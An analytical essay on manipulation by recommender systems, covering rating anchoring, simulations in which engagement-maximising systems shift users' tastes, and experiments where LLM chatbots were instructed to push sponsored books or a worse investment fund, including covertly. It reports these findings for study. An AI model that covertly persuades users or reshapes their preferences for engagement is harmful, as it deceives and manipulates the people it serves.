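Adomavicius and colleagues use the term "preference pollution" for a recommendation's effect on the rating someone gives after consuming an item, when designers and users expect no such effect. A service that knows what number it displayed could try to subtract the effect. If w is the weight a viewer gave to the displayed number, then

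own rating = (submitted rating − w × displayed number) / (1 − w)

The correction is difficult because w differs between people. Suppose three viewers see 4.5 and submit 3.5. The corrected rating is 3.5 for a viewer who ignored the number, 2.96 for one with a weight of 0.35, and 2.0 for one with a weight of 0.6. If the service applied the average weight to all three, it would lower one rating that needed no correction and leave another almost a full star too high.

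*De-biasing user preference ratings in recommender systems* (2014) reports tests of an algorithm that adjusted ratings known to be biased. The results were "very problematic", most likely because anchoring varies so much between users and items. The researchers concluded that it is better to prevent the bias when collecting ratings, and some of the screen designs they tried reduced it. But the later display experiments showed that a better design doesn't remove the effect while the prediction is visible.

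*Longitudinal Impact of Preference Biases on Recommender Systems' Performance* simulates a recommender system that keeps learning from biased ratings. These biases can come from the system's ordinary forecasting errors, with no seller involved. Over time, they significantly reduced the accuracy of the system's predictions and left users with less relevant and less varied items. Large biases did disproportionate damage, and the effects were greater for items that were less popular or less distinctive. The researchers also found that past ratings alone are unlikely to be enough to remove the bias, and they evaluated two methods that use additional information a platform could collect.

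This result is gloomier than the one for Cara's comedy, where an honest error soon disappeared. The results probably differ because her example leaves out other viewers and the choice of what to watch. On a real service, her inflated rating would also raise the forecasts for other viewers. The service may also never show a film whose forecast is too low, so nobody watches it and corrects the mistake.

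### Why a system might gain by changing people's tastes

The system discussed so far only predicts ratings. Many companies train systems to increase engagement (how much people click, watch or buy), and some train them to maximise total engagement over a long period. Such a system can increase that total by changing its users' preferences.

Suppose Cara watches three episodes an evening when the service offers her comedies and two when it offers thrillers. The service has far more thrillers, and after ten evenings of them she would prefer thrillers and watch four episodes an evening. Over 30 evenings, comedies would produce 30 × 3 = 90 episodes, while thrillers would produce 10 × 2 + 20 × 4 = 100. A system trained to maximise each evening's viewing would keep offering her comedies. One trained to maximise the 30-evening total could learn to offer thrillers because that sequence led to more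 viewing, whether or not the system can intend anything.

*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) points out that some tastes are easier to satisfy, either because more content suits them or because people with strong tastes engage more. A system can also gain by making users more predictable, since it then wastes fewer recommendations.

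Some long-run incentives to bias recommendations do not work through users' tastes. In *Dynamic Recommendation Bias*, Drugov and Jeon (2026) model a platform that pays fixed fees for content, as Netflix does, and so gains nothing immediately by favouring one film over another. It may still favour its own films to strengthen its position in future negotiations with suppliers. It may also favour whichever content looked better in advance, even a supplier's, because that raises the benefit users expect from the service.

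### A simulation of shifting tastes

Carroll and colleagues used simulated users to test whether a system would shift users' tastes when it had an incentive to. They represented each user's taste as a direction, like a compass bearing, and all the users started near 130 degrees. At each step, a user chose an item from a list and was more likely to choose one that matched her taste. Her taste then shifted towards one that she expected the available content to satisfy better. The researchers made users with certain tastes more predictable, so that a system could get more engagement by moving users towards those tastes.

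They compared a short-sighted system, which maximised engagement at the current step, with one that learned by trial and error to maximise total engagement over the long run. The long-run system moved users' tastes far from where they started and concentrated them in one region. The short-sighted system did the same to a lesser degree, so a company can't avoid shifting tastes just by using a system that doesn't plan ahead.

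The researchers judged the shifts against two baselines, the tastes users started with and the tastes they would have developed under random recommendations. For each baseline, they scored how engaging a user's chosen items would have been to someone with those tastes. A low score means the system was satisfying tastes very different from the baseline. The penalised versions of both systems were trained on the sum of all three scores, so shifting tastes far from the baselines counted against them.

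| System | Engagement | Score by starting tastes | Score by tastes after random recommendations | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-run | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Short-sighted, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-run, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The unpenalised long-run system got 31 per cent more engagement than the short-sighted one. But the items users chose had about zero value when judged by the tastes they started with.

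The penalised long-run system has the best total, as expected, because the researchers trained it to maximise that total. Its success shows that the penalty can control the shifts in this setting, but it doesn't show that the total is the right measure of users' interests. Carroll and colleagues call the loss of engagement slight, but engagement falls by 30 per cent, from 7.49 to 5.28, and a company might not give that up voluntarily.

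In these comparisons, the researchers knew exactly how the simulated tastes changed. A real company would have to estimate this, so the researchers also trained a model to infer tastes from 7,500 simulated histories of lists and choices. Systems trained with this model ranked in the same order, with true totals of 15.52 with the penalty and 3.36 without it. But the model overestimated the total for the unpenalised long-run system from the table, at 8.91 instead of 6.33, so a company that relied on such estimates might underestimate how far its system had shifted people's tastes.

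Ashton and Franklin object to using random recommendations as a baseline because they ignore meta-preferences. They describe another approach, by Everitt and colleagues, in which a system could choose content using the tastes a user would have had without it. The system would then gain nothing by changing her tastes, though someone would still have to estimate what those tastes would have been.

These results come from a simulation. Carroll and colleagues say they chose a set-up in which the long-run system would act on its incentive, and that this will not happen in all real settings. They also assumed that people drift towards tastes that are convenient to satisfy. The experiment therefore shows that training for long-run engagement can produce a system that shifts people's tastes, but it does not show that any existing service does so.

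### Evidence from a real platform

There is much less public evidence from working services. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems*, by Kalimeris, Bhagat and other researchers at Harvard and Facebook, uses "preference amplification" to mean that a user's interests narrow towards what the system recommends, and notes that this can increase engagement. But Facebook (2021) reported that when it tested a way of reducing people's exposure to problematic content, their overall engagement rose by 2 per cent.

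This result suggests that companies don't always profit from catering to narrowing tastes. But it is one company's account of its own product, and the company measured what people saw and how much they engaged, not whether their tastes had changed. A year later, Carroll and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence on preferences occurs in practice.

### Shopping with a chatbot

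There is better evidence on another kind of optimised influence, a shopping assistant that can argue for a product. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book from a catalogue of about 5,500, using either an ordinary search page or a chatbot running on one of five leading language models. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored. In some groups, they only listed the sponsored books first. In others, they also instructed the chatbot to persuade people to choose them.

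| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page, sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade covertly | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Each participant's detection score is the share of sponsored books among those they identified as promoted. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero. In the group whose chatbot had plain instructions to persuade, only 22.3 per cent noticed any bias.

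The effect came from the persuasive text. Switching from search to chat made no significant difference when the chatbot described the books neutrally, but telling it to persuade added 34 percentage points. The chatbots rarely fabricated claims. They wrote longer and warmer descriptions of sponsored books and were more likely to attach caveats to the others. Those caveats predicted a sponsored choice better than any other tactic, followed by flat descriptions of the alternatives. These are only correlations, because the chatbots adapted their tactics to each conversation. The experiment also didn't vary a personal predicted rating, so it can't show whether such a rating would add to the text's effect.

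The labels may have helped more than the lack of a significant result suggests. The share of people choosing a sponsored book fell from 61.2 to 55.5 per cent, and the published standard errors are consistent with anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1. The two groups also took part in different weeks. Still, more than half of the people who saw labels chose a sponsored book, compared with the 20 per cent expected by chance.

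Afterwards, participants could keep their book or take a dollar. Between 30 and 39 per cent kept the book, with no significant differences between groups, which Salvi and colleagues take as a sign that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But most people in every group preferred a dollar to a book from a catalogue whose books cost $7.40 on average, so few can have felt strongly about their choice. The chatbot's sponsored books also came from the five closest matches to each request, so they were probably about as suitable as the others, and people could have been just as happy with them without any special conviction.

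The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the same choice again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the three groups with a persuasive chatbot, and by an insignificant 1.2 points in the search group. This is close to a practical use of Christman's history test, which depends on whether people would accept an influence once they knew about it. Roughly one in seven of those who had kept a book changed their minds. The others may have accepted the influence or simply liked the book.

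With books, it is hard to say whether anyone chose badly. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, avoided this problem by offering participants two virtual index funds, one strictly better than the other. A chatbot that promoted the better fund increased correct choices by over 20 percentage points, and one that promoted the worse fund reduced them by almost 30. Telling participants that the chatbot came from a bank with an interest in their choice did not weaken the effect. Human advisers who earned money for persuading people were significantly less effective than the chatbots.

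Both experiments measured a single decision, so they don't show whether the influence grows. Salvi and colleagues think repeated use could build trust in the assistant or make people more sceptical of it.

### Which accounts change their verdict?

Repetition makes the most difference to accounts based on autonomy. One inflated score leaves Cara in control of her tastes, since its effect is at most half a star. If her liking changes, four weeks of inflation could raise it from 3.0 to 4.6, and the fact that she would object to the cause would no longer be trivial. If only her ratings change, she keeps her tastes however long the inflation lasts, and the verdict stays the same.

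Repetition also weakens the defence that displayed predictions give users information. When Cara sees 3.53 in the second week, the number comes from her own rating, which the first forecast had already raised. If she treats it as fresh evidence about her taste, she counts the same mistake twice. The forecast is still the system's real estimate, but it deserves less weight than an independent one.

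For Noggle and for Susser and colleagues, a seller who inflates a score is manipulating viewers from the first week. Repetition adds to the harm but doesn't change the kind of act it is. Time can matter for learned inflation, though, because the company gathers evidence. If it displays 5 stars every week and viewers keep answering 3.7, its engineers can see that the number isn't a good forecast, and leaving it up becomes deliberate. But if viewers' tastes have moved to match the forecasts, the data may show no gap from which anyone could detect the problem.

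Optimisation divides the accounts more sharply. A long-run system like the one in the simulation can show accurate numbers and descriptions and let users choose freely, while its choice of what to offer moves their tastes to where they are easiest to satisfy. As with learned inflation, Noggle and Susser and colleagues would look for a person with the relevant intention, while Klenk can call it manipulation on the basis of its function alone. He would have to say the same of a short-sighted system trained on engagement, even though it shifts tastes less. Christman's test is whether users would object if they learned how their tastes had changed, and a viewer who had always wanted to like thrillers might not.

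The persuasive chatbot is an easier case, because someone instructed it to promote particular books. Susser and colleagues would count the covert version as manipulation, since it was instructed to hide what it was doing. The labelled version identified the sponsored books but didn't disclose that the chatbot was giving the other books a worse write-up. A reader could therefore know that a book was sponsored and still mistake the caveats about the others for honest advice. Noggle would call that manipulation if whoever instructed the chatbot wanted people to think worse of those other books than they deserved.
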